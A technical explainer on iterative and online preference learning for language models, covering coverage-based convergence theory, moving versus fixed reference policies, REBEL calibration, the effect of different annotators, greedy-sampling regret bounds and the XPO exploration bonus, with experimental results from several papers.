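*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* made an early theoretical case for the loop in 2023. Its hybrid algorithm starts from an existing dataset. In each round it fits a reward function to all the labels so far and computes the best KL-regularized policy for that reward. It then collects m new comparisons, each between a response from this policy and one from the reference policy.

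The analysis assumes that the reward is linear in d features of the response, so a comparison is informative about the difference between its two responses' features. Let v be the average features of π\*'s responses minus those of the reference's. Let Σ be the matrix that adds up, over the old pairs, each feature difference multiplied by its own transpose (plus a small constant on the diagonal). The quantity √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) then measures how uncertain the old data leave the reward gap between π\* and the reference. It is small if many old pairs differ in the direction of v. The coverage assumption for T rounds is

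(mT)^(1−α) · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) ≤ C_cov, for some α between 0 and 1.

If the old dataset is about as large as the mT new comparisons, α is about ½, and the assumption requires the uncertainty to shrink with the square root of the number of pairs. Llama 2 had roughly these proportions, with 1.5 million existing comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. The assumption is far weaker than global coverage because the old pairs need to be informative in only one direction, from the reference towards the optimum.

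The guarantee (Theorem 2) says that, after roughly d·log d rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π_t) ≲ d/√m + √d · C_cov · (mT)^(α−1),

leaving out logarithms, constants that depend on the scale of the reward, and a KL term that only tightens the bound. The first part of the bound covers the risk that the policy overrates its own responses. Fresh labels on those responses reduce that risk directly, so the algorithm can do without the pessimism of offline methods such as χPO. The second part covers the risk of underrating the responses of π\*, and here the bound relies entirely on the old dataset.

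This weakens the theorem as an argument for collecting new labels. The same paper's pessimistic offline algorithm has an error bound of the same form as the second part alone. The paper argues that new labels are still worth collecting because the theorem's bound ignores whatever coverage the new pairs provide, and this coverage should be much better once the policies approach π\*. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

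The experiments used a reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human annotators. The offline learner received 77,000 labels at the start, while the hybrid learner received 25,000 and had a budget of 52,000 more during training. Because both had the same number of labels from the same annotator, neither more labels nor a better annotator can explain a gain. The paper reports that its methods significantly outperformed DPO. In a larger run starting from Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained model reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2.

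### Rounds, old pairs and the choice of pair

Later implementations differ in how often they collect labels, what they do with old pairs and which responses they compare. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides a complete open recipe that contrasts with the simpler algorithms of Guo and Kim.

| Source | New pairs | Old pairs | Responses compared | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
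| *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, hybrid version | in rounds | kept | one from the policy, one from the reference | reward model in place of people |
| Guo and colleagues | at every step | discarded | two random samples | language model |
| Dong and colleagues | three rounds of 20,000 prompts | kept | best and worst of eight | reward model |
| Kim and colleagues | three to five rounds | discarded | two random samples | reward model |

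Guo and colleagues labelled a new batch of 128 pairs before every update, so the labels always described the current policy. This requires an automatic annotator. Human annotators have to work in rounds because they cannot label a batch between two updates. Labels collected in rounds become outdated as the policy trains on them. Dong and colleagues made two passes over 20,000 pairs at a batch size of 128, so by the end of a round the policy had been updated about 300 times since it wrote the responses.

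If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a label remains valid evidence about the reward however much the policy changes, which is a good reason to keep pairs from earlier rounds. Old pairs also prevent the policy from returning to responses it has learned to avoid. In the three-response example, once the labels have driven y₃'s probability close to zero, the next batch contains no comparisons with y₃. If the earlier pairs have been discarded, y₃'s probability can then rise again until a later batch includes y₃ and corrects it. But old pairs also dilute the new ones. By the third round, if all rounds are the same size, only a third of the accumulated dataset comes from the latest policy.

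**Choice of pair.** Two random samples are often about equally good, so choosing between them is close to a coin toss. Dong and colleagues therefore sampled eight responses to each prompt (one passage of their paper gives sixteen), half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, which gives less varied responses. They ranked the responses with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. If the rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, and the best and worst of eight by 2.8. A Bradley–Terry annotator would pick the better response about 76% of the time at the first gap and 94% at the second.

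The best of eight sampled responses is still one that the model might well have given anyway. Picking it shifts the sampling distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2. Best-of-eight sampling gives a clearer signal about responses the policy is reasonably likely to produce, but it won't uncover a good response that the policy almost never produces.

Ranking also makes the labels deterministic, which the theory does not allow for. DPO fits the reward gap to the win rate. If y₁ beats y₂ in 75% of comparisons, the fitted gap is 1.1, but if y₁ wins every time, the gap is infinite. A reward model that always prefers y₁ therefore sets no finite target, and the learning rate and length of training largely determine how far the policy moves. Extreme pairs are also more likely to contain the reward model's mistakes, since a response can come first out of eight because the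 model overrated it.

### What happens when the reference moves

All four algorithms in the table keep the starting model as the reference. Some implementations instead replace it with the latest policy after each round, which changes the target of training.

Suppose that each round is solved exactly and the reference is always the previous round's policy, π_k. The solution of the KL-regularized problem is then

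π_(k+1)(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

The factor exp(r/β) enters once per round, so after K rounds

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( K · r(x,y)/β ).

This is the optimum for a KL weight of β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.05 have the same target policy as one round at β = 0.01. As K grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward.

The three-response example shows how fast this happens. With y₃ left out, the optimum gives y₁ a probability of 75%. With a fixed reference, the policy reaches 75% in the first round and stays there. The table shows what happens if the reference moves.

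| Round | Probability of y₁ | Average reward | Objective J | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.14 | −0.14 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 38% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.30 | −0.07 | 18% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.37 | −0.17 | 7% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.8% |

Average reward rises throughout, but by the third round the policy is worse on the original objective than the untrained reference. After five rounds, the policy's shift away from the original reference wrongly implies that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ 99.6% of the time. The loop also runs out of useful data. Only about eight of 1,000 pairs sampled after the fifth round contain two different responses, and a pair of identical responses provides no training signal.

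This may not matter to a developer who cares only about reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a moving reference resembles classic policy-gradient methods, which limit the size of each step but ultimately maximize reward alone. A developer who knows the number of rounds in advance can also multiply β by that number to arrive at the intended policy. Collapse also may not be visible after a few rounds of imperfect training. A model from the company Snorkel, which used the previous round's policy as its reference, still achieved a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, according to Dong and colleagues.

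The reference model is separate from the weights that a round starts from. Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's weights but kept the original model as the reference in the loss. This halved the training time without a visible loss of quality. That reduction would be expected if each round trained only on its new pairs, for a total of 60,000, compared with 120,000 when starting over each round on a growing dataset.

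### The test with REBEL

Kim and colleagues tested the compounding argument on REBEL, a method from 2024 that uses the latest policy as its reference. REBEL takes scores r̃ from a reward model in place of preference labels. It samples two responses from π_k and minimizes the squared error

( β log( π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) ) − β log( π_k(y₁|x)/π_k(y₂|x) ) − ( r̃(x,y₁) − r̃(x,y₂) ) )².

Their correction subtracts the reward that the policy has already absorbed. It replaces r̃ with

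r̂_k(x,y) = r̃(x,y) − β_c · log( π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

If β_c equals β, the next policy is proportional to π_k · exp(r̂_k/β). π_k cancels, which leaves π_ref · exp(r̃/β). The target is therefore the same in every round, although the loss still refers to the latest policy.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for five rounds with each method. The starting model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.97%.

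| Round | REBEL | REBEL with calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.84% | 39.02% |
| 2 | 43.02% | 42.16% |
| 3 | 43.81% | 42.67% |
| 4 | 43.63% | 43.90% |
| 5 | 42.90% | 44.07% |

As Kim and colleagues predicted, REBEL peaks in the third round and then declines, while the calibrated version keeps rising. But REBEL declines by only 0.9 points, and the final gap between the two methods is only 1.2. In the first round, π_k is still the reference, so the correction is zero and the two methods have the same objective if they use the same β. Their scores in that round still differ by 1.8 points. Unless the two runs had different settings in that round, chance alone can produce differences as large as the later ones.

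The schedule for β is another possible explanation. Kim and colleagues used the recommended values for REBEL, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², in the first three rounds and then repeated the last value. REBEL's peak therefore falls in the third round, where the recommended schedule ends. The correction was also much weaker than in the derivation. At β_c = 0.0003 and β = 0.01, it removes only 3% of the accumulated tilt per round. If such rounds were solved exactly, the policy would approach π_ref · exp(r̃/β_c), which is far more concentrated than intended.

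A win rate also doesn't measure collapse directly, because a policy that always gave the truly best response would win nearly every comparison. A falling win rate suggests that the policy has started to exploit errors in the reward model, and a compounding tilt would make this exploitation worse. The algebra is a sound reason to keep the reference fixed, but this experiment adds only modest support. In the same study, DPO with a fixed reference scored 39.83%, 43.16% and 45.44% over three rounds, compared with 41.26% for offline DPO after three epochs.

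### How much depends on the annotator

The 2024 experiments that popularized online DPO used models that are now far out of date, but still show how strongly the results depend on the labels. Guo and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model, XS, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as annotator. They gave the annotator each pair in both orders and averaged its scores to cancel any bias toward the first position. On the TL;DR summaries, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

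Human raters then compared the best model from each method. Online DPO won 64% of the comparisons on summaries and lost 8%. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. The online versions of two related losses, IPO and SLiC, won by similar or larger margins on summaries. Online DPO produced longer responses, which raters tend to favour, but its summaries also scored higher than the other methods' at equal length.

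These comparisons changed both the responses and the labeller, since the offline models learned from human labels on old responses and the online models learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on new ones. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization runs with smaller models as annotators, and Gemini Pro judged the results.

| Annotator | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
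|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

Labels from all three annotators improved the starting model, even when the annotator was no larger than the policy. But only the largest annotator's labels produced a model that beat offline DPO. Training on fresh samples with mediocre labels worked less well here than training on old samples with human labels. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with labels from the smaller XS model won 59% of the time against offline DPO.

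*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all the apparent gain from training on AI feedback, whether by reinforcement learning or DPO, to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning than to provide the feedback. If that is right, better demonstrations might achieve much the same gain. However, the 82.3% for the XS annotator suggests that feedback can help without a stronger model, at least on summaries.

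A reward model takes less compute to run than a larger annotator, but one trained only on the old comparisons adds no new preference information. Guo and colleagues trained one online DPO model using a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset of PaLM 2-L's preferences. It won less than 30% of the time against a model whose responses PaLM 2-L had labelled directly during training. Some of that gap may be due to the errors that any reward model would make in imitating a larger annotator.

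Dong and colleagues used reward models, arguing that judging responses usually generalizes better than writing them. They trained theirs on a broad mix of public preference datasets and applied the loop to a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after three rounds of iterative DPO. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the iterative model stayed within about 1.5 points of the offline one.

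When they replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, the win rate was 20.7%, slightly below offline DPO, and the answers became longer. UltraRM's scores correlated more strongly with answer length, at 0.19 on average compared with 0.06 for their own model. Adding a small length penalty to their own reward model shortened the answers by 42% and raised the win rate to 38.1%, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 29.1 to 22.1. Changing the labels thus affected the results about as much as switching from offline to iterative training.

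Guo and colleagues showed that developers can exploit the same dependence. Telling the annotator to prefer helpful and short responses reduced the average length from about 120 tokens to 90 and lowered human quality ratings from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72. Telling it to prefer helpful and very short responses reduced the length to 40 tokens and the rating to 3.26, slightly above the starting model's 3.19.

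### Implementations in 2025 and 2026

The basic loop is still in use. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO with best and worst responses, much as in the 2024 recipe. It reports that this method consistently beats offline DPO but requires a lot of generation and annotation.

Much of the newer work aims to use more information from each judgement than which response won. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the responses and used the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning. They report that scores agreed with human judgement better than binary choices did, and that their method outperformed Guo's. Kim and colleagues tested a version of the loop that trains on the reward model's estimated win probability for each pair, so that near-ties aren't treated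 as clear wins. With a fixed reference, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 43.99% after three rounds, slightly below on-policy DPO's 45.44%, though the uncorrected rates were almost equal.

Other developers use online labels without the DPO loss. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. Opus gave scores and detailed comments, and a second copy of Haiku used the comments to grade further responses. The paper used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training directly on the expert's scores was the upper benchmark, but the paper describes this as impractical for ordinary training.

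## Why labelling on-policy samples can improve coverage by itself

The basic loop of online DPO uses passive sampling, so it does nothing to seek out untried responses. Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) make the strongest theoretical case that this doesn't keep the policy close to where it started. They argue that coverage changes during training. An update that brings the policy closer to the optimum also makes its next samples more informative about the optimum, so the following update is even more accurate.

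### Coverage measured on features

The theory describes each response by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x,y), with total length at most 1. A linear softmax policy reweights the reference according to these features:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( θ·φ(x,y) ).

The reference policy has θ = 0. Kim and colleagues assume that the optimal policy has a parameter θ\* within a known distance R of zero. For each prompt, β·θ\*·φ(x,y) equals the true reward up to a constant. Training the policy then means finding θ\*. The features stay fixed, which is an idealization because a neural network's features change as it trains.

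A comparison gives information about a direction in feature space only if its two responses differ in that direction. The average squared difference between two random responses is twice their variance, so the feature covariance V(π), which records the variance in every direction, measures how informative a policy's samples are. The coverage of the optimum by a policy π is the smallest C for which

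u·V(π\*)u ≤ C · u·V(π)u for every direction u.

Suppose there are two possible responses, with a single feature equal to 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The reference policy gives the second response 1% of the time, and the optimal policy gives it half the time. The feature's variance is 0.0099 under the reference policy and 0.25 under the optimal policy, so C is about 25. Only 2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy contain both responses, compared with 50% of pairs from the optimal policy.

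This C is at most the largest probability ratio π\*/π, which is 50 here. It can be much smaller, because a response the policy almost never gives may share features with common responses.

The argument depends on the worst coverage among all policies near the optimum. Let C(r) be the largest C for any policy whose θ lies within distance r of θ\*. At r = 0 the policy is the optimum, so C(0) = 1. For any r, C(r) is at most e^(2r), because a parameter difference of r changes the exponential term and the normalizing constant by a factor of at most e^r each.

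### The cost of staying with the reference

For learners that use only pairs from the reference, Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the error can fall once good responses have started to appear (Theorem 2.2).

In their construction, each of d responses has its own feature. The optimum is one of many nearly uniform policies, and the learner must work out which. The reference strongly favours one response and makes each of the others e^R times less likely. With n comparisons, every method has a worst-case expected error of at least the order of

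KL(π\* ‖ π̂) ≳ min( C(R)/n, 1/d² ),

where C(R) is about e^R. (This form measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the error in θ is at least of the order of √(d·C(R)/n).)

The earlier example of thin data, with one response at 94% and ten at about 0.6% each, is this construction with d = 11 and R = 5. About 88% of the pairs sampled from the reference contain the common response twice, so their labels compare a response with itself and give no information. A uniform policy would produce identical pairs only 9% of the time. An offline learner keeps wasting labels at the same rate however much it has learned, because all its pairs come from the reference.

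### What one round of labels achieves

Now suppose that the current policy lies within distance r of the optimum, and that annotators label n fresh pairs from it. Proposition 3.1 bounds the distance after the next DPO update, in four steps:

1. Fitting the labels gives win probabilities whose mean squared error, on pairs from the current policy, is about d·log(n)/n.
2. Errors in win probability become errors in reward difference. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large reward gaps, where a small error in probability can hide a large error in reward, so this step costs a factor of up to e^(4βR).
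3. The squared error in reward differences, averaged over those pairs, equals 2β² times the variance of the mistaken reward along the direction from θ\* to the new θ.
4. The coverage coefficient converts variance under the current policy into variance under the optimum, at a cost of C(r).

The last step also requires the optimum's responses to vary in every direction. Its covariance must be at least λ > 0 in each, and λ can't exceed 1/d. With probability 1 − δ, the new radius then satisfies

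r_next² = C(r)/N, where N = n·λβ² / ( 52·e^(4βR)·d·ln(9βRn/δ) ).

N is the batch size divided by the bound's constants. Only C(r) changes from round to round, and it falls as the policy approaches the optimum.

### How the rounds compound

In the worst case, C(r) = e^(2r), so a starting radius of 3 gives an initial coverage of e⁶, or about 403. We also set N to 403. The table shows the guaranteed radius after each batch for on-policy sampling and for a learner that draws every batch from the reference and pools them all. The last column shows on-policy sampling with batches a tenth of the size.

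| Batches | On-policy, N = 403 | Reference only, N = 403 | On-policy, N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.58 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 168 |

Both methods draw their first batch from the reference policy, so both reach a radius of 1.0. Coverage at that radius is at most e², or about 7.4, so by this bound the second on-policy batch is more than 50 times as informative as the first. By the third round, coverage is close to 1 and almost all of the remaining error comes from label noise. A learner that keeps sampling from the reference policy would need about 360 batches to reach a radius of 0.053.

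The on-policy learner achieves this even though it discards each batch after using it. Its final radius depends only on the last batch and on whether the previous policy was close enough to produce good samples.

The general proof follows the same lines. It assumes that the square root of C(r) is a convex function of r, which holds for e^(2r). Plotted against r, the next radius √(C(r)/N) is then a curve that bends upward. If N is large enough, the curve lies below the line ηr across a whole interval, where η is any chosen shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. A radius within that interval shrinks by at least the factor η in each round until it reaches the lower end. Theorem 3.2 concludes that after K rounds

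‖θ_K − θ\*‖² ≤ max( e²/(η²N), R²·η^(2K) ).

The squared distance also bounds the KL divergence between the learned policy and the optimal policy in both directions. The first term is the noise floor for a single batch and does not involve coverage. The second term falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

### When the first batch is too small

The condition on N does depend on coverage. In the last column of the table, the guaranteed radius after the first batch is 3.2, slightly larger than before training. The policy may now cover the optimum worse than the reference did, so the guarantee for the second batch is weaker, and the bound soon becomes meaningless.

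In this example, the radius shrinks from the start only if N is above about 45, which is C(3)/3². The theorem requires N to be at least about 179 when β = ⅓, because the one-step bound holds only if the new radius is at most 1/(2β).

The policy doesn't necessarily get worse when the bound fails. The constraint on θ keeps the true distance below 6, whatever value the recursion gives. But improvement isn't proven below the threshold, and Xie and colleagues' two-response case shows that passive sampling can actually get stuck.

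Discarding data makes the problem worse. If the learner in the last column drew its first two batches from the reference and pooled them, the radius would be 2.2. Successive on-policy batches of 40 would then reduce it to 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3 in the simplified recursion.

With ten features, β = ⅓ and a 5% risk of failure, N = 403 in the recursion corresponds to roughly 30 billion comparisons per batch, even with the most favourable λ. The constants come from a proof designed for generality, so real training may need vastly fewer labels. The theorem supports the pattern of a slow start and fast finish, but developers can't use it to choose a batch size.

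### How many comparisons on-policy sampling saves

Corollary 3.3 puts the lower bound and the convergence theorem together. It assumes that d grows at most polynomially with R, and that β is proportional to 1/R, which keeps the true rewards bounded. To bring θ within ε of θ\*, an offline learner needs at least the order of

C(R)/ε²

comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs a total of about

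max( R²/ε², C(R)·ln(R/ε) ),

leaving out logarithms and the polynomial dependence on d and λ. Both learners must pay C(R) to begin with, because both start from the reference. Offline, the demand for accuracy multiplies that cost by 1/ε². On-policy, it multiplies it only by a logarithm, and the remaining 1/ε² term has no coverage factor.

For example, suppose C(R) = 10,000, R = 9 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to one. The offline figure is then a million and the on-policy figure is about 45,000. The on-policy advantage disappears if a developer needs only a rough answer, with ε near 1.

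The assumption about β matters because the one-step bound contains the factor e^(4βR), which grows exponentially with R if β stays fixed. Kim and colleagues show that on-policy sampling still does better if β is below ¼ and the target error is small enough. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which meets the condition on β.

Equal batches also use more labels than necessary. Early rounds need many labels because coverage is poor, and the last round needs many because the target is precise, but the rounds in between need fewer. In the recursion, batches with N of 403, 100 and 620 reach a radius of 0.053 with a total of about 1,120, compared with 1,612 for four equal batches. Kim and colleagues prove that, if coverage rises fast enough with distance, such a schedule can keep the total comparable to that of the first and last batches alone.

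### On-policy DPO on summaries and chat

In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for five rounds on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task. In each round, the current policy wrote two summaries per post and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better one. They trained the offline baseline for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Both methods used β = 0.1, and GPT-5 mini compared the summaries from each trained model with those of the starting model.

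Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO made large gains in win rate and reward score. Offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch. This comparison is cleaner than Guo and colleagues' original because the same reward model labelled the data for both methods and the offline pairs also came from the starting policy.

However, the comparison does not hold the number of labels fixed. By the end, the on-policy learner had seen five times as many different pairs as the offline learner, which reused its first batch. In the recursion, reusing that batch would leave the radius at 1.0. The corollary concerns a learner that keeps collecting new pairs from the reference, whose radius would reach 0.5 after four batches. Including such a learner as a baseline would have shown how much of the gain came from where the samples were drawn and how much from having more of them.

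The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with β = 0.05 and used a different reward model, ArmoRM, as the annotator. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without the correction for answer length.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.97% | 31.37% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.26% | 41.18% |
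| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16% | 40.99% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44% | 43.54% |

On-policy DPO finishes 4.2 points ahead on the corrected measure and 2.4 points ahead on the other. The spread across runs isn't reported, but two runs in the REBEL experiment that should have matched in their first round differed by 1.8 points, so the corrected gap is probably more than chance. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two final models' averages differ by about 0.2 points, and both are higher than the starting model's.

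Offline DPO beats the first on-policy round on both measures and is slightly ahead of the second on the uncorrected one. This is probably partly because the offline model has made three passes over its data, while the on-policy model has made only one after its first round. Under the theory, on-policy sampling also has no advantage in the first round, because the samples still come from the reference model, but it should have one from the second round on, as it does here. The gains per round of 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points are also consistent with convergence, although most training shows diminishing returns.

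A reward model supplied every label in both experiments. This made the labels deterministic, which the theorem does not allow for. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on an imperfect annotator's labels converges to that annotator's preferences, so better coverage can at best make the policy match the reward model's preferences more closely.

A learner can also fit the differences between the reward model's scores directly, as REBEL does, which removes the randomness of the labels. Kim and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted rewards then falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. Their proof uses a related definition of coverage, based on average absolute deviations.

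### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

A separate argument for passive sampling comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They measure regret, the total shortfall over all the policies used during training:

Regret(T) = Σ ( J(π\*) − J(π_t) ), summed over T rounds.

J is the usual KL-regularized objective. In each round, the learner collects one comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then refits its reward model to all the labels so far and adopts the policy that is optimal for that estimate. Wu and colleagues call this greedy because the learner adds no bonus for uncertainty, though the policy itself remains stochastic.

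In ordinary bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, greedy choices can fail badly. Even the best algorithms, which explore deliberately, have worst-case regret that grows as √T. Wu and colleagues prove, however, that the regret of greedy RLHF grows only as log T (Theorem 2).

The KL penalty makes this possible in two ways. First, it reduces the effect of small errors in the reward. J is flat near its maximum, so the shortfall grows with the square of the error. In the three-response example with β = 1, overestimating the reward gap between y₁ and y₂ by 0.1 produces a shortfall of 0.0009, and overestimating it by 0.2 produces a shortfall of 0.0035. The squared error after t comparisons is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the total shortfall over T comparisons grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T, which grows like log T. Without the penalty, the shortfall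 can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√t, so the total can grow like √T.

Second, the penalty forces some exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference's. The current policy therefore never stops sampling anything that the optimum might use. It may sample it extremely rarely, though, and this is where the constant comes from. The theorem gives a factor of exp(1/β), but the last line of the proof has

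(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1),

multiplied by log T and a measure of the complexity of the reward class. At β = 0.05 this factor is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The shortfall in a single round can't exceed 2, so the bound gives no information until training has used well over 10¹⁹ comparisons.

Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether the extra dependence on β is fundamental. They also obtain log T regret for general preferences, including cyclic ones, but in that case the constant grows like exp(9/β).

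Their result is evidence that a learner can do without a bonus, but much weaker evidence that it should collect data online, because their theorem for a fixed dataset (Theorem 4) has nearly the same constant. When the responses come from the reference policy, the shortfall after n comparisons is at most of the order of exp(2/β)/(β·n), which matches the average shortfall online apart from the logarithm and the complexity measure. A benefit from moving the sampling policy appears only in an analysis that tracks how coverage changes, like Kim and colleagues'.

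The simulations used six fixed responses and small linear models. At β = 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods with a bonus, with slightly higher total regret. Wu and colleagues also tried β = ½ and β = ⅓. These values are several times larger than those used for language models, and with so few responses there is little risk of missing a good one. The exponential factor would matter most at smaller values of β, which they did not test.

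### Finding only the best response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains an even stronger guarantee by using an easier measure, temperature-zero regret. In each round, this is the difference in true reward between the best response and the one the fitted reward model ranks highest. It does not depend on the policy's probabilities, so a reward model with the wrong gaps between responses incurs no regret if it still ranks the best one first.

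Under Kang's assumptions, the total of this regret stays below a fixed constant however long the greedy loop runs (Theorem 4). The main assumption is that, in every reward function the learner considers, the best response to almost every prompt beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. Together with a technical condition that keeps the reward class compact, this means that a reward function causes either no regret or at least a certain amount. Those that cause regret also fit the labels worse by at least a certain amount, so the chance of choosing one falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the expected regret adds up to a finite total.

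The margin condition is hard to defend for text, because two answers that differ by a comma are about equally good and the set of possible responses includes all such variants. Kang replies that the condition concerns candidates that differ meaningfully, since people can't reliably distinguish the rest, but the theorem takes the maximum over everything the reference model can produce. Developers also can't search that whole set, so they pick the best of a modest number of samples.

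Even for a simulation, Kang had to search for a suitable problem. The simulation has the same design as Wu and colleagues', and the program generated 47 random problems with six responses each before it found one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. Kang also acknowledges that the class of reward functions included one that violates the margin condition by scoring all responses equally. Over 50 runs at each of three values of β from ⅓ to 1, the regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, while the sampling policy remained random.

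Like Wu and colleagues' result, this one gives no reason to prefer online data. Kang proves that with a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons (Theorem 5), and with a better constant than in the online case. The online constant is worse because the proof covers sampling policies that have drifted from the reference. For rewards of size at most B, this drift reduces the guaranteed difference in fit by a factor of exp(4B/β), and the regret bound grows with the square of that factor.

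The offline constant avoids this factor but still depends on coverage. If two candidate reward functions differ only on a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples, their expected losses differ by about one part in a million. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with the inverse square of that difference, so it would be many trillions.

### How the constants grow as β falls

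The table compares the factors that grow exponentially in 1/β, for rewards of size at most 1. For Kim and colleagues, the factor is the worst possible value of C(R) when R = 1/β.

| β | Kim and colleagues, e^(2/β) | Wu and colleagues, (4/β)·e^(2/β+1) | Kang, e^(8/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 80 | 3,000 |
| ⅓ | 403 | 13,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |

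The columns bound different quantities, so their sizes can't be used to rank the methods. Kim and colleagues' factor of e^(2/β) is only an upper limit. Their theorem depends on the actual coverage of the features, which may grow only polynomially if rare good responses resemble common ones. The other two proofs use the worst-case probability ratio directly, so their bounds stay just as large even when the reference policy already covers the optimum well.

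## Adding a bonus for exploration

The exponential factors in these bounds come partly from loose proofs, but Xie and colleagues use their two-response problem to prove that passive sampling can take exponentially long to find a good response. Their method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss to lower the probability of familiar responses, so that the policy tries others. Other researchers proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time, and later papers have questioned whether these bonuses encourage exploration as intended.

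### How long passive sampling can fail

In the two-response problem, the good response has reward 1 and the ordinary one has reward ½. The reference gives the good response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is 8% at β = 0.05 and about four in a million at β = 0.01. The optimal policy nevertheless gives the good response almost every time. At β = 0.01, switching from the reference to the optimal policy raises the reward by ½ and adds a KL penalty of 0.125, so the objective J rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

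Until online DPO draws the good response, every pair contains the ordinary response twice and gives no training signal, so the policy stays at the reference. The chance of never drawing the good response over the ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds in the proof is about 37%. The number of rounds is only about 6 at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Dong and colleagues labelled fewer than half that many pairs in their three-round loop.

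These figures depend on the reward scale, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. With rewards of 5 and 2.5, the figure of 134,000 rounds already applies at β = 0.05, a common setting.

In the proof, the learner can choose only between the reference policy and the optimum, and ties go to the reference. Gradient descent would also stay at the reference, since a zero gradient leaves the model where it started. A more important simplification is that labels on the ordinary response give no information about the good one. If both responses shared features with other common responses, labels on those other responses could lead the policy to the good one without a bonus. Kim and colleagues' convergence theorem is most useful in that situation.

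### The extra term in XPO

XPO changes both the pairs and the loss. Each round has three steps:

1. For a new prompt x, draw one response y from the current policy and one response ỹ from the reference.
2. Have an annotator compare them, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. Find the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, added up over all pairs so far, plus the bonus term

α · Σ log π(ỹ|x), summed over all reference responses so far.

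The positive number α sets the strength of the bonus. Setting α to 0 would reduce the method to online DPO with a different choice of pairs. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

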